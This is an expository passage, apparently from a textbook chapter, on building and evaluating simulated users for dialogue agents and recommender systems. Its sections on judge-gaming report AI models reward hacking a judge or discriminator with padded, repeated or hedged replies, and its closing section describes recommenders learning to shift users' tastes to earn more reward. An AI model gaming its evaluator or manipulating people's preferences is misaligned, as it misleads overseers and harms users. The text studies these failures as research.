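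The estimated probability of an option is its share of the successful decisions at that point:

$$\theta_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* counts how often option *j* at decision point *i* led to a match. For a repeated choice, such as whether to add one more constraint, the probability of stopping is 1 divided by the average number of choices the caller made. If three callers made one, two and two choices (an invented example), the average is 5/3 and the probability of stopping is 0.6.

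The method can only learn from acts the simulator can produce. Even when Keizer and colleagues corrected the simulator's state after every mismatch, it could reproduce only 59% of the real callers' turns. Their other version, which abandoned a conversation at the first mismatch, reproduced 33% on the training data. Turns the simulator could not reproduce did not affect the probabilities, although they may contain the behaviour the designers did not anticipate.

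The version with 33% coverage still fitted new recordings better than hand-set probabilities did. Keizer and colleagues compared how often simulated and real callers used each type of act, using a distance measure where 0 means identical frequencies. The distance fell from 0.56 to 0.15. When they also counted the slots and values in each act, it fell only from 1.78 to 1.42, so the simulator matched how often people inform or ask much better than it matched what they inform or ask about.

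Keizer and colleagues also tested a simulator that always took the most probable option. It predicted individual replies better than the randomized version, with an F-score (a measure of overlap between predicted and real acts) of 47% compared with 40%. But its distance on types of act was 0.84, worse than with the hand-set probabilities. If 60% of callers accept an offer and 40% ask for another, a simulator that always accepts makes the best prediction for a single caller but never represents the 40% who ask for another.

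### Simulating speech-recognition errors

These probabilities describe what callers said, but a telephone system receives only its speech recognizer's output, which can contain errors. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues ran a trial with people in which the recognizer's word error rate was about 30%. A system that always received the simulated caller's exact act would not need to learn when to confirm a detail.

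Developers therefore put an *error model* between the simulated caller and the system. Keizer and colleagues built one by hand that turns the caller's act into an *n-best list*, a ranked list of acts the caller may have performed. For example, the list for inform(drinks=beer) might give wine a confidence of 0.5 and beer 0.3. The system can then act on the first entry, as in the conversation about the bar, or ask which drink the caller meant. Keizer and colleagues tested their policies at 11 error rates from 0 to 50%.

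The data needed to choose realistic errors are hard to find. Recordings of two people talking contain no recognition errors, and recordings of an existing system contain only situations that its policy created. Stuttle, Williams and Young (2004), in *A framework for dialogue data collection with a simulated ASR channel*, proposed having a person play the system while software adds simulated automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors to the user's words before that person receives them. The errors then do not depend on the policy of any particular machine.

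An error model can also make callers too easy to understand. The 2006 survey criticizes the simulators of the time for ignoring that misunderstandings become more likely when a system asks for several things at once. Pietquin's framework also allows the caller to mishear the system, but Balog and Zhai note that many later simulators receive the system's dialogue act directly, so the simulated users understand every question perfectly, however badly the system phrases it.

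### Replacing the stack with a neural network

With an agenda-based simulator, someone still has to write down which acts can follow a given system turn. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon had already reduced this work in 2005 by describing each moment of a conversation with about 290 features and learning how strongly each one predicted the next act. El Asri, He and Suleman (2016), in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, went further by training a neural network on the whole conversation.

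After each system turn, their simulator records four things: what the system did, which details it got wrong or left out, which constraints the caller has already stated, and which requests remain open. The network's encoder compresses the sequence of these records into a single vector, and its decoder uses the vector to produce one or more acts, such as an inform followed by a request. The caller still has a fixed goal of constraints and requests. In the basic version, the network chooses only the type of act, and a separate step randomly picks which remaining constraint or request to mention.

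El Asri and colleagues trained the simulator on 1,612 conversations with restaurant-search systems and tested it on conversations with a system that used a different policy. Its F-score was 0.27, compared with 0.18 for an agenda-based simulator and 0.09 for a bigram model. It was clearly better at predicting the next reply, but the results of Keizer and colleagues suggest that a higher F-score does not prove that a simulator behaves more like a real caller.

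Another experiment tested whether the network could learn the order in which people mention their preferences. Among real callers with preferences about food, price and area, 72% mentioned food first. The simulated callers also mentioned food first most often, but only 48% of the time.

Later simulators produced words as well as acts. Kreyssig and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation*, trained a network to write the caller's sentence directly and let the caller's goal change when the system reported that it could not meet that goal. GenTUS, a 2022 simulator by Lin and colleagues, generates both an act and a sentence, and uses a list of valid slots and values to block impossible acts. Balog and Zhai point out that such models become harder to interpret and control as they handle more of the simulation. A developer can read an agenda to find out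 why a simulated caller repeated itself, but a network has no such readable record. The simulator will also lack any conversational path that is missing from its training data.

### One caller or an average of many

Both the older and the neural models estimate probabilities from many callers, so a simulated caller may not behave consistently from turn to turn. Suppose half of all callers give one detail per turn and the other half give three. A simulator fitted to their combined turns would choose between one and three at random each time. Over five turns, only one simulated caller in 16 would behave the same way throughout, as all the real ones did. The average number of details per turn would be correct, but a system trained on these callers could not learn to adapt to the person it is talking to.

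Schatzmann and colleagues raise this objection in the 2006 survey. They argue that expertise, cooperativeness and patience should differ between callers but stay the same within a conversation. Goals should be able to change during a conversation, because people often work out what they want as they talk. A traveller may insist on a window seat until a much cheaper flight turns out to have only aisle seats. The agenda-based model allows such changes, but the developer still has to know what prompts them and how often they happen.

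According to Balog and Zhai, a developer who wants to vary how cooperative a neural simulator's callers are needs a label for cooperativeness on each training example. The simulator does not learn separate personalities just because its training data contain them. To add the labels, someone has to listen to the recordings and judge whether a caller who gave short answers was being uncooperative or had been asked short questions.

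## Building a simulator from a language model

A developer can make an instruction-tuned language model simulate a patient or uncooperative caller by describing the caller in plain English, along with everything else the simulated user should know and do. This doesn't require labelled recordings.

### The role-playing prompt

A role-playing prompt normally contains the user's goal, the facts the user knows, rules for revealing them and a signal for ending the conversation. For the Seattle booking, it could read:

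> You are a customer writing to an airline. You want to fly from New York to Seattle on 14 June in the cheapest economy seat, but you can't leave before ten in the morning. You have one bag to check and don't want insurance. Write one short message at a time. Mention a detail only when the agent asks for it or gets it wrong. If the agent asks for something that isn't written here, say you don't have it. Once the agent confirms the booking, reply only with FINISHED.

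The τ-bench customer prompt, reprinted in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), has similar rules, as does the prompt in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025).

Even with these rules, a model may state the date, the time limit, the bag and the insurance in its first message, so the agent never has to ask a question. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, divided each task into pieces of information and recorded when the user revealed them. The first message revealed 56% of the pieces on average in real conversations, compared with 70 to 77% when prompted assistant models played the user. Suh and colleagues copied the first message from a real conversation in two of their three role-playing simulators. This avoids the problem at the start but requires recordings.

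A model may drift from its goal, for example by accepting the seven o'clock flight because the agent recommends it. It may also invent a frequent-flyer number when the agent asks for one. The agent's search then fails, and the test counts the failure against the agent. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to look for such errors in retail conversations from a later version of τ-bench. With an ordinary prompt, the simulated customer violated a constraint in 45% of conversations, left part of its goal unfinished in 18.5% and invented facts in 16%.

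The stop signal is unreliable too. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the user in Gul and colleagues' tests, gave it in only half of its conversations. Some models also start talking like the assistant, for instance by offering to compare fares for the agent. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations for agents that operate computers, calls this role drift. It prompts the simulator to remain the one who provides information rather than requests it.

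### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organized and unambiguous replies. People asking for help rarely write like this, partly because typing takes effort.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues tried to make assistant models write more like real users by improving their prompts. They told the models to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos, and they kept the prompt that best predicted real users' messages. GPT-4o still opened its conversations in much the same way. It scored 74% on a measure that is higher when opening messages share fewer words, compared with 94% for real users. Naous and colleagues also found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

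Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this tendency in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B (the numbers it computes while processing text). They had the model write two reflections on each of 720 recorded conversations, one from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's, and subtracted the average activations for the assistant reflections from those for the user reflections. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, the subtraction largely cancels the topic and leaves a direction associated with being the user. Most of the 20 assistant traits they examined were modestly opposed to this direction, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative.

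Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes is called *steering*. Without steering, the model wrote a request for help with flat-pack furniture that instructed the assistant to review the manual, organize the parts and tools, and explain each step, whereas with steering it only asked for help. A judge model rated how closely the requests resembled those of real users on a five-point scale. Steering raised the rating from 1.5 to 3.8, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to about 1.

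Steering was less successful at reproducing when people give up. Jeong and colleagues had the model read real conversations and predict the turn at which the user would leave. The strongest steering raised the share of conversations in which the model predicted an exit from 48% to 67%, but the model identified the correct turn in only 4.4% of them, the same rate as without steering. Steering along this direction makes a model less like an assistant but doesn't give it knowledge of what real users do.

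### Fine-tuning on the user's side of conversations

Recordings of real users can supply some of that knowledge. In ordinary assistant training, the model learns to predict the assistant's replies. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles, so that their model, UserLM, learned to predict the user's messages. For a conversation with *K* user messages, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log U_\phi(u_t \mid z, h_t)$$

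where *φ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters, *z* for the user's intent, *h<sub>t</sub>* for the conversation before turn *t* and *u<sub>t</sub>* for what the user wrote. The last term is a special end marker that follows the assistant's final reply, so the model also learns when people stop. A conversation with three user messages therefore provides four training examples.

The recordings don't include a statement of each user's intent, so Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o write one from each conversation. They kept the intents general because the model would learn to copy an intent that included every detail. Without any intent, a developer could not direct the simulator to a chosen task.

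The evaluation used *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On conversations from a separate collection, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4 for the users' messages, compared with 20.8 for the best prompted model and 36.3 for an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size.

UserLM worked better when its training started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no assistant training, than from an instruction-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, however, the 8-billion-parameter base model was slightly worse at predicting what users write, with a perplexity of 40.9 compared with 36.3 for its instruction-tuned version. Assistant training may therefore make a model harder to retrain as a user simulator without making it worse at predicting users beforehand.

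Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators stay in role by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A simulator that then supplied an answer had started acting as the assistant. The UserLMs stayed in role better than the prompted models.

In coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced a language model prompted to play the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic because real users phrase things indirectly. But a simulator can also lower the score by leaving out a requirement. In Gul and colleagues' tests, UserLM conveyed 88% of the information when a task had one piece of it, but only 47% when a task had seven. Those tests used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the 17-point drop came from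 omissions. UserLM probably omits requirements partly because it was trained on general intents and so had little practice conveying an exact list.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to match one recorded message at a time. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a whole conversation, including whether the customer ever mentioned the bag. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning as the last of three training stages for simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

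In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next message, as in UserLM, from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections. The second stage uses ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's replies. From these reports, the simulator learns to write a thought before each message, and the agent receives only the message. For example, a simulated customer might think that a fare is too high but ask only whether there is anything else that day.

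In the third stage, the simulator makes eight attempts at each exercise, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the average of the eight. The exercises come from 23 existing simulation tasks and a new one on difficult behaviour. For the new task, Phan and colleagues used 13 behaviours, such as adding requirements after the agent has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and judging an answer by a standard the user never stated.

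Although Phan and colleagues describe these behaviours as derived from the ThoughtTrace conversations, the list mostly existed already, and the conversations supplied examples and frequencies for it. GPT-5.6 searched all 2,155 conversations, starting with 16 categories that the researchers had written. It then merged three forms of rudeness into one and dropped topic drift, which it had never found. Only four of its 862 annotations fell outside the original list, and none became a new category.

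To practise a behaviour, the simulator plays a customer talking to a fixed support agent. A judge model scores how clearly the behaviour appears (*e*), its timing (*p*), its naturalness (*n*) and its consistency with the facts of the case (*c*):

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The formula halves the reward if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. At the start of this stage, 41% of the larger model's attempts contained announcements such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now", but these largely disappeared within 50 training steps. The formula gives little weight to consistency with the facts, so a conversation with perfect marks for everything else and none for consistency would still earn 0.9. Consistency hardly changed during training. One third of the exercises asked for no special behaviour, and the simulators remained cooperative in these.

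Phan and colleagues tested each stage by removing it. Without the first stage, rewards on many tasks fell early in reinforcement learning, although they ran each condition only once. The second stage mainly repaired damage from the first. On a role-play test called MISTAKES, the original Qwen model scored 60.7 and wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering. After training on users' messages alone, it scored 25.7 and wrote 56 words. Reinforcement learning without the reported thoughts raised the score only to 36.0, and the reasoning shrank to a single word. The finished simulator, trained with the thoughts, scored 63.0 and reasoned at about the original length.

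Training MIMESIS on the 13 behaviours raised its similarity to human customers on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2 on a 100-point index. Another simulator, Osim-8B, scored slightly higher, at 80.4. In a different test, a judge model distinguished simulated conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, compared with 91% without the behaviour training.

MIMESIS also had the highest overall score on the SOUL suite, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. This is weaker evidence, because the suite consists of the same 23 kinds of task that MIMESIS trained on. GPT-5.5 was also the judge both in training and in the SOUL tests that needed one, so the simulator may have learned to produce what GPT-5.5 scores highly.

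### When a simulator games its judge

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports poor results from training a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. A judge model compared each attempt with what the person had actually said, and rewarded similar meaning and complete information.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became worse at predicting people's replies. The average log-probability it gave to real replies (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4. A version that could reason before replying earned even higher scores, but its log-probability fell to −10.2. Neither version won any matchups in a blind comparison with human replies.

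The model had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word and ask needless clarifying questions. It also put several alternative replies in brackets, so that one might match. Gandhi and colleagues tried filters and a reward based on length, but new tricks replaced the old ones. Their judge was the same small model they were training, and the tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. A strong judge may therefore reduce the problem, though they didn't train with one.

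Their alternative uses no judge. The model writes a thought *m*, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the real reply *u*. Averaged over thoughts, this is a lower bound on how well the model predicts the reply:

$$\log p(u \mid h) \ge \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\log p(u \mid h, m)\right]$$

A thought receives a higher reward than others sampled for the same conversation only if it makes the person's actual words more likely, so padding the reply does not raise the reward. The log-probability improved to −1.24, versus −1.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the blind comparison, the two methods won 49.75% and 47.25% of the time against human replies, but with only 100 samples and two annotators, this difference could easily be due to chance.

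### Keeping a fluent simulator on task

Predicting real replies doesn't guarantee that a simulator conveys everything a task requires. Gul and colleagues therefore trained UserLM-2.0 with a reward for both naturalness and staying on task:

$$R = Q\,(C + N + T)$$

*Q* is 0 if the simulator copies its instruction, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. *C* is the share of the required information that the simulator conveyed, according to a judge model. *N* is 1 if the conversation passes as real and 0 otherwise. *T* is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if it ends too early and 0 if it never ends the conversation. A conversation that conveys four of five requirements, passes as real and ends too early would earn 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

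Gul and colleagues determined *N* with a small classifier, or *discriminator*, trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When they left the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to get the maximum naturalness reward by writing longer messages over fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that tricks that had fooled an earlier version would stop working.

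The simulators were then tested against three detectors that had not been used in this training. UserLM-2.0 fooled at least one of them in 72% of conversations. A version with no naturalness reward did so in 42%, more than the version with the fixed discriminator (11%) or the two versions that used judge models for naturalness (14% and 24.5%).

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if at least one detector classifies it as real, it conveys at least 80% of the required information, it ends properly, and it has none of the faults that make *Q* zero. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator, a fine-tuned model by Suh and colleagues. Of the real conversations, 80% were valid. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13% when it had seven pieces of information to convey.

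But fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. The strictest detector, which was trained specifically on the simulator under test, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 25% for the same model before reinforcement learning and 96% for human conversations. The reward made the simulator much better at its task but also left patterns that a specialized detector could recognize more easily.

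ARGUS keeps a prompted model on task by storing the user's goal outside the conversation, in a stack like that of the 2007 agenda. GPT-5.1 first converts the written goal into a user profile and a list of tasks, some of them conditional. On each turn, the language model, rather than a set of probabilities, determines any changes to the stack. It then writes a message based on the updated stack.

Zheng and colleagues' judge scored each simulator on whether it kept to the facts, followed its rules, progressed towards the goal and used the correct format. On the retail tasks, the stack raised the combined score from 73 to 91 with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 50 to 73 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Constraint violations fell by about half, to 22% of conversations. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* had instead proposed that the model rewrite a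 text record of its progress before each turn. With the larger Qwen model, that method scored 63, lower than the ordinary prompt. On an easier set of travel and restaurant tasks, the stack made little difference, and three of the six models scored slightly lower with it.

Zheng and colleagues also examined conversations in which the agent had succeeded. The simulated customer had broken at least one of its own rules, for example by revealing key information too early, in 34% of these conversations with ARGUS and 48 to 61% with the other simulators. These scores measure whether the simulator follows its instructions, so a simulator could score perfectly and still write like an assistant. The stack also requires a goal that divides into tasks, and a mistake in the initial conversion can persist through the whole conversation.

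### Choosing between the routes

Gul and colleagues tested a prompted model, a fine-tuned one and one with added reinforcement learning on the same 2,000 tasks. The cost column shows their estimated cost of producing 100 valid conversations.

| Simulator | Real conversations needed | Required information conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | none | 80% | 10% | $205.20 |
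| UserLM, fine-tuned | about 344,000 for training | 64% | 50% | $0.16 |
| UserLM-2.0, with reinforcement learning | about 199,000 in all | 88% | 72% | $0.11 |

The prompted model is so expensive mainly because only 7% of its conversations, which cost about 14 cents each, count as valid. The rest almost always fail because they don't sound human or don't end properly. A developer who only needs the customer to state the right facts would pay far less than the amount in the table. The estimates also leave out the cost of training. UserLM took 227 hours to train on four graphics processors, and the first stage of MIMESIS took almost five days on 32. Gul and colleagues also warn that a model trained on real conversations may repeat users' private information.

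ARGUS can run without any human recordings, but it needs at least two model steps for every user message. To reduce this computation, Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger model's simulated conversations, keeping only steps that passed every check, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86 on the retail tasks, compared with 73 for the 235-billion-parameter model with an ordinary prompt.

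For a booking agent whose score depends on the final database, an explicit agenda is the best starting point, because a correct agent can fail the test if the simulator invents a single date. For a writing assistant, it matters more that the simulator phrases things and withholds information as people do, so a simulator trained on real users' messages is a better choice. If no such messages are available, prompting a language model to play the user is still an easy way to find obvious faults in an agent, provided that someone reads the failed conversations to check whether the agent or the simulator made the mistake.

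## Simulating the users of recommender systems

People who use a video app or an online shop click, watch, skip or leave, but rarely write anything. These actions are easier to generate than a message to a booking agent because they have no wording to imitate, but they are harder to interpret. Someone who skips a video may dislike the topic, have seen the video before or have run out of time.

Someone opening a video app may only want to pass the time, whereas a caller booking a flight usually knows the destination before the call starts. What the app shows people may also change their tastes. A simulator for recommenders therefore needs rules for what the user picks from a list, when the user leaves, and how the user's tastes change.

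### A minimal simulator

The simulator below has the same main parts as RecSim, a toolkit for simulating users of recommender systems that Ie, Hsu and colleagues built at Google (*RECSIM*, 2019). The formulas here are simplified, and all the numbers are invented.

Each video *i* has a list of features *x<sub>i</sub>*, with a 1 for its topic and a 0 for every other topic. It also has a quality *q<sub>i</sub>* between −1 and 1, which the user discovers only by watching. The user has a list of tastes *v*, with a number for each topic from −1 (dislikes it) to 1 (loves it). The user's interest in the video is *v·x<sub>i</sub>*, which equals their taste for its topic.

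When the app shows a list *L*, the user picks one video or skips them all. The probability of picking video *i* is

$$P(i \mid L, v) = \frac{e^{\beta\, v \cdot x_i}}{1 + \sum_{j \in L} e^{\beta\, v \cdot x_j}}$$

This is a *softmax*, or *multinomial logit*, rule. The 1 in the denominator represents skipping, and *β* determines how reliably the user picks the most interesting option. At *β* = 0 the choice is completely random.

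After watching, the user's satisfaction *s* is the average of interest and quality. The user starts with a number of minutes to spend. Each video uses up its length, but a satisfying one gives back 2*s* minutes, and the user leaves when no time remains. Finally, the taste for the topic just watched changes:

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k + \eta\, s\,(1 - |v_k|)$$

A satisfying video raises the taste and a disappointing one lowers it. The last factor shrinks the changes as the taste approaches either extreme, and *η* sets their overall size.

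Suppose a user has a taste of 0.6 for cooking and 0.2 for celebrity gossip, and has ten minutes to spend. Let *β* be 2 and *η* be 0.5. The app always offers one cooking video and one gossip video, each four minutes long.

| Step | Chance of cooking, gossip, skipping | Video watched | Satisfaction | Minutes left | Taste for gossip afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57%, 26%, 17% | gossip, quality 0.8 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.40 |
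| 2 | 51%, 34%, 15% | cooking, quality −0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 51%, 34%, 15% | gossip, quality 0.4 | 0.4 | none | 0.52 |

The user leaves after the third video. If the same user returns the next day, the chance of picking gossip from the first list will be 40% instead of 26%. The recommender receives only clicks and viewing times, so it has to infer the user's tastes and satisfaction.

Under the softmax rule, adding a second, nearly identical cooking video to the first list lowers the simulated user's chance of skipping from 17% to 11%. A second cooking video would hardly change the mind of a real person who wanted neither cooking nor gossip. A policy trained on this simulator could therefore learn to fill its lists with near-copies.

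### RecSim, Virtual Taobao and KuaiSim

RecSim lets developers replace each of these parts, for instance with a choice rule in which the user goes down the list in order, or a taste rule that affects moderate tastes most. Ie and colleagues wanted to find out which algorithms work under which assumptions. They did not fit the parts to logs, and they did not expect anyone to deploy the trained policies.

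One RecSim test compared an algorithm that tried out topics to learn each user's interests with a recommender that used only the average user's interests. When simulated users cared much more about topic than quality, the exploring algorithm got clicks on 25.2% of its recommendations, compared with 17.6% for the other. When topic and quality mattered about equally, the rates were 9.8% and 9.6%. The benefit of exploring therefore depended on how much weight the developer gave to topic in the user model. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that RecSim's user and item models are too simple, and that it is hard to choose accurate probabilities for them without enough data.

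In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) fitted a simulator to the behaviour of real customers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. They used a random ranking policy for some of the site's product searches and collected about 400 million records. One neural network learned to generate customers and their search requests, and another learned to predict whether a customer would buy something, turn the page or leave. They also trained a discriminator to distinguish simulated interactions from real ones, and rewarded the simulated customer when the discriminator classified its interactions as real.

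Virtual Taobao does not represent products explicitly. The search engine's action is a list of numbers that control the ranking. The simulated customer responds to those numbers, the page number and its own fixed features. Customers' tastes never change in the simulation, so a policy trained there cannot learn to change them.

Shi and colleagues then tested a trained policy on real customers, who bought something on 10.1% of the result pages it produced. The rates for two policies trained directly on the logs were 9.6% and 9.8%. This is direct evidence that training on simulated customers can help with real ones. However, the two policies trained on the logs were simple regression models, so the test doesn't show whether the policy trained in simulation would have beaten Taobao's usual search engine.

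The live tests also showed that Virtual Taobao was less accurate for policies that differed a lot from past ones, and that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the simulator but poorly on the real site. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for actions whose numerical values were unusually large. A policy trained with this penalty consistently sold more to real customers than one trained by the same method without it. The penalty limits how far a policy can move from the logged behaviour, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

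*KuaiSim* (2023) criticizes earlier simulators for simplifying feedback and for being inconsistent with real data. It uses logs from the short-video app Kuaishou, which record likes, follows, comments and forwards as well as clicks. It also simulates whether users return after a session, so developers can train a recommender to bring them back the next day. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) argues that simulators must model how recommendations affect the user, and tests existing methods in nine simulated environments.

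Researchers still use Kuaishou logs to simulate users. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, Si and Wei (2026) tested a method for adjusting how many items a recommender considers. They used 19 simulator configurations based on Kuaishou and film-rating data. In every configuration, at least one version of the method recommended a wider range of items than its competitors. Because the users were simulated, these results don't show whether real viewers would want the wider range.

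Other researchers have replaced the fitted response model with a language model. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (2025) does this partly because it is hard to tell why older simulators prefer one item to another. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), the simulated user reads a page of titles and short descriptions, and can click on an item to read a longer description. WebSim, the test platform of *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), presents items in a grid and records which ones the simulated user received and clicked. Simulated users can now respond to what an item is about, but a plausible reason for a click doesn't show that a real user would have clicked.

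### Users who discuss what they want

A conversational recommender asks people about their tastes, so its simulated users need consistent opinions as well as the ability to converse. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, Zhang and Balog (2020) took each simulated user's opinions from a real person in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They sampled eight films that the person had rated, including at least one the person liked.

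The simulated user's opinion of a genre is the average of its ratings for the films in that genre, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it likes two comedies (1 each) and dislikes a third (−1), its average for comedy is 1/3, so it says it likes comedies. A simpler version of the simulator had a record of which films the user had watched, but chose yes or no with equal probability whenever the recommender asked whether the user liked one, so the user could say it liked every horror film it had watched and then say it hated horror.

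Zhang and Balog combined these preferences with an agenda like that of the 2007 simulator. If the recommender responds appropriately to the user's last act, the simulator removes that act and moves on to the next. Otherwise, it adds a replacement act with the same purpose. Their model has six main kinds of user act, such as stating a preference, asking for similar films and ending the conversation. They used 25 human conversations with each of three film recommenders to estimate how often one act follows another. The participants had to continue until they got a recommendation they liked, so the conversations contain little evidence about when people give up.

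The three recommenders ranked in the same order with real and simulated users on a reward that favoured completing the task in few turns. They were also scored on the share of turns in which they responded appropriately. With real users, system B scored 86% and system A 83%. With the simulator version that had consistent preferences, B scored 85% and A 87%, although crowd workers had judged this version the most human-like of the three. Because there were so few human conversations, the three-point difference between A and B with real users may be due to chance.

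This version also had much shorter conversations, averaging 6.2 turns with system A compared with 9.2 for real users. It stopped as soon as it found a film it liked, whereas people often kept exploring. Its higher rewards therefore came partly from this stopping rule.

A language model can talk about films more freely, but it may reveal the target film. Testers often choose this film in advance and count a success when the recommender suggests it. The simulated user needs some information about the film to recognize a good suggestion. If its prompt contains the title *Alien*, it may say that it wants "something like *Alien*", or describe a crew trapped on a spaceship with a creature that hatches from eggs. The recommender then only has to identify a film that the user has already named or described.

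*How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu et al., 2024) examines this kind of leakage. Giving a simulator the target film can make it behave unlike a real user, even if it never mentions the title. A person asking for a recommendation usually doesn't know which film they will choose, and might accept a different one. A simulator whose target is *Alien* can reject ten good suggestions, then accept *Alien* without learning anything about the film.

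Developers can reduce leakage by giving the simulator a few general features instead of a title, and by searching the conversations for the title and distinctive plot details. But a language model may infer the film from the features alone. Zhang and Balog's simulator has no single right answer, because it uses a set of preferences and can accept any film that fits them.

### Simulated customers in a real shop

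*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated customers with the specific people they were supposed to represent. Forty participants used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks each. One group shopped for a monitor and a wedding outfit, and the other for an office chair and a hiking jacket.

Before shopping, the participants answered a 15-minute survey about their background, personality and shopping habits. Sun and colleagues turned each person's answers into a prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then did the same two tasks on the real site. This gave them 80 human sessions and 80 simulated ones to compare in pairs. The participants and the simulated users also answered questions about the experience.

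The conversations were about equally long, with 1.9 turns for people and 2.1 for simulated customers. Sun and colleagues also report close agreement on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. But all the human participants chose a product, so a simulator that always bought something would have scored 1. The test therefore couldn't show whether simulated customers leave without buying when a person would.

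Simulated customers clicked on 1.9 recommended products per session, compared with 1.2 for people, and clicked on suggested questions about six times as often. The two groups' sequences of actions had little in common, with an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated customer chose the same product as its human counterpart in only one or two of the 80 pairs; Sun and colleagues give the rate as 1.3% in one place and about 2% in another.

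Some of this difference may not be due to simulator error. A person repeating the task a week later might also choose another monitor, especially if Rufus recommended different ones. Measuring this would have required some participants to shop twice.

The differences in feedback are more worrying if simulated customers are to be used to find faults. One human participant was frustrated because Rufus got his gender wrong and offered unsuitable clothes, and others missed being able to see many products at once. The simulated customers rarely complained and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organized, but they rated their satisfaction with the chosen product lower, at an average of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for people. The study doesn't settle which group preferred Rufus to ordinary search, because Sun and colleagues contradict themselves on this.

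### When the recommender changes its users

If tastes respond to recommendations, a recommender can get more reward by changing what people like than by giving them what they already like. In the minimal simulator, suppose the app shows one video at a time and the user never runs out of time. Every cooking video has a quality of −0.6, and every gossip video has a quality of 0.8. At first, the user watches a cooking video with probability 77% and a gossip video with probability 60%, so a recommender rewarded only for the next click will show cooking videos.

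After three gossip videos, the user's taste for gossip has risen from 0.2 to 0.72, and the probability of watching another is 81% and continues to rise towards 88%. Over 100 recommendations, a policy that always shows gossip gets about 87 clicks, while one that always shows cooking gets about 77. A learning algorithm rewarded for total clicks will tend to choose recommendations that get fewer clicks at the start but make the user click more later. Nobody has to program it to change the user, because the user's taste is part of the environment and shifting that taste can increase the reward.

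Evans and Kasirzadeh call this *user tampering*. Carroll and colleagues (2022) consider all the changes in taste that a recommender causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they propose estimating these changes before deployment and penalizing the undesirable ones. This requires deciding which changes are undesirable and estimating how tastes would have developed without the recommender.

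That decision is difficult because the same mechanism can look like a benefit. In one RecSim study, users started out interested in low-quality topics, and a recommender with a long horizon led them towards better ones. Ie and colleagues present this as a success. The gossip viewer above also ends up more satisfied by the simulator's measure. Whether the change is good for the person depends on whether they would approve of it, which the simulator does not model.

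A recommender with a short horizon can still change its users. Another RecSim study divided content into "chocolate", which gets a lot of immediate engagement, and "kale", which gets less but slowly increases satisfaction. A recommender rewarded only for the next click serves chocolate, which gradually lowers the user's satisfaction even though the recommender isn't rewarded for lowering it. With a longer horizon, it is rewarded for serving kale. The tampering argument is therefore about which changes a long-term reward favours, and it doesn't imply that short-term rewards are safe.

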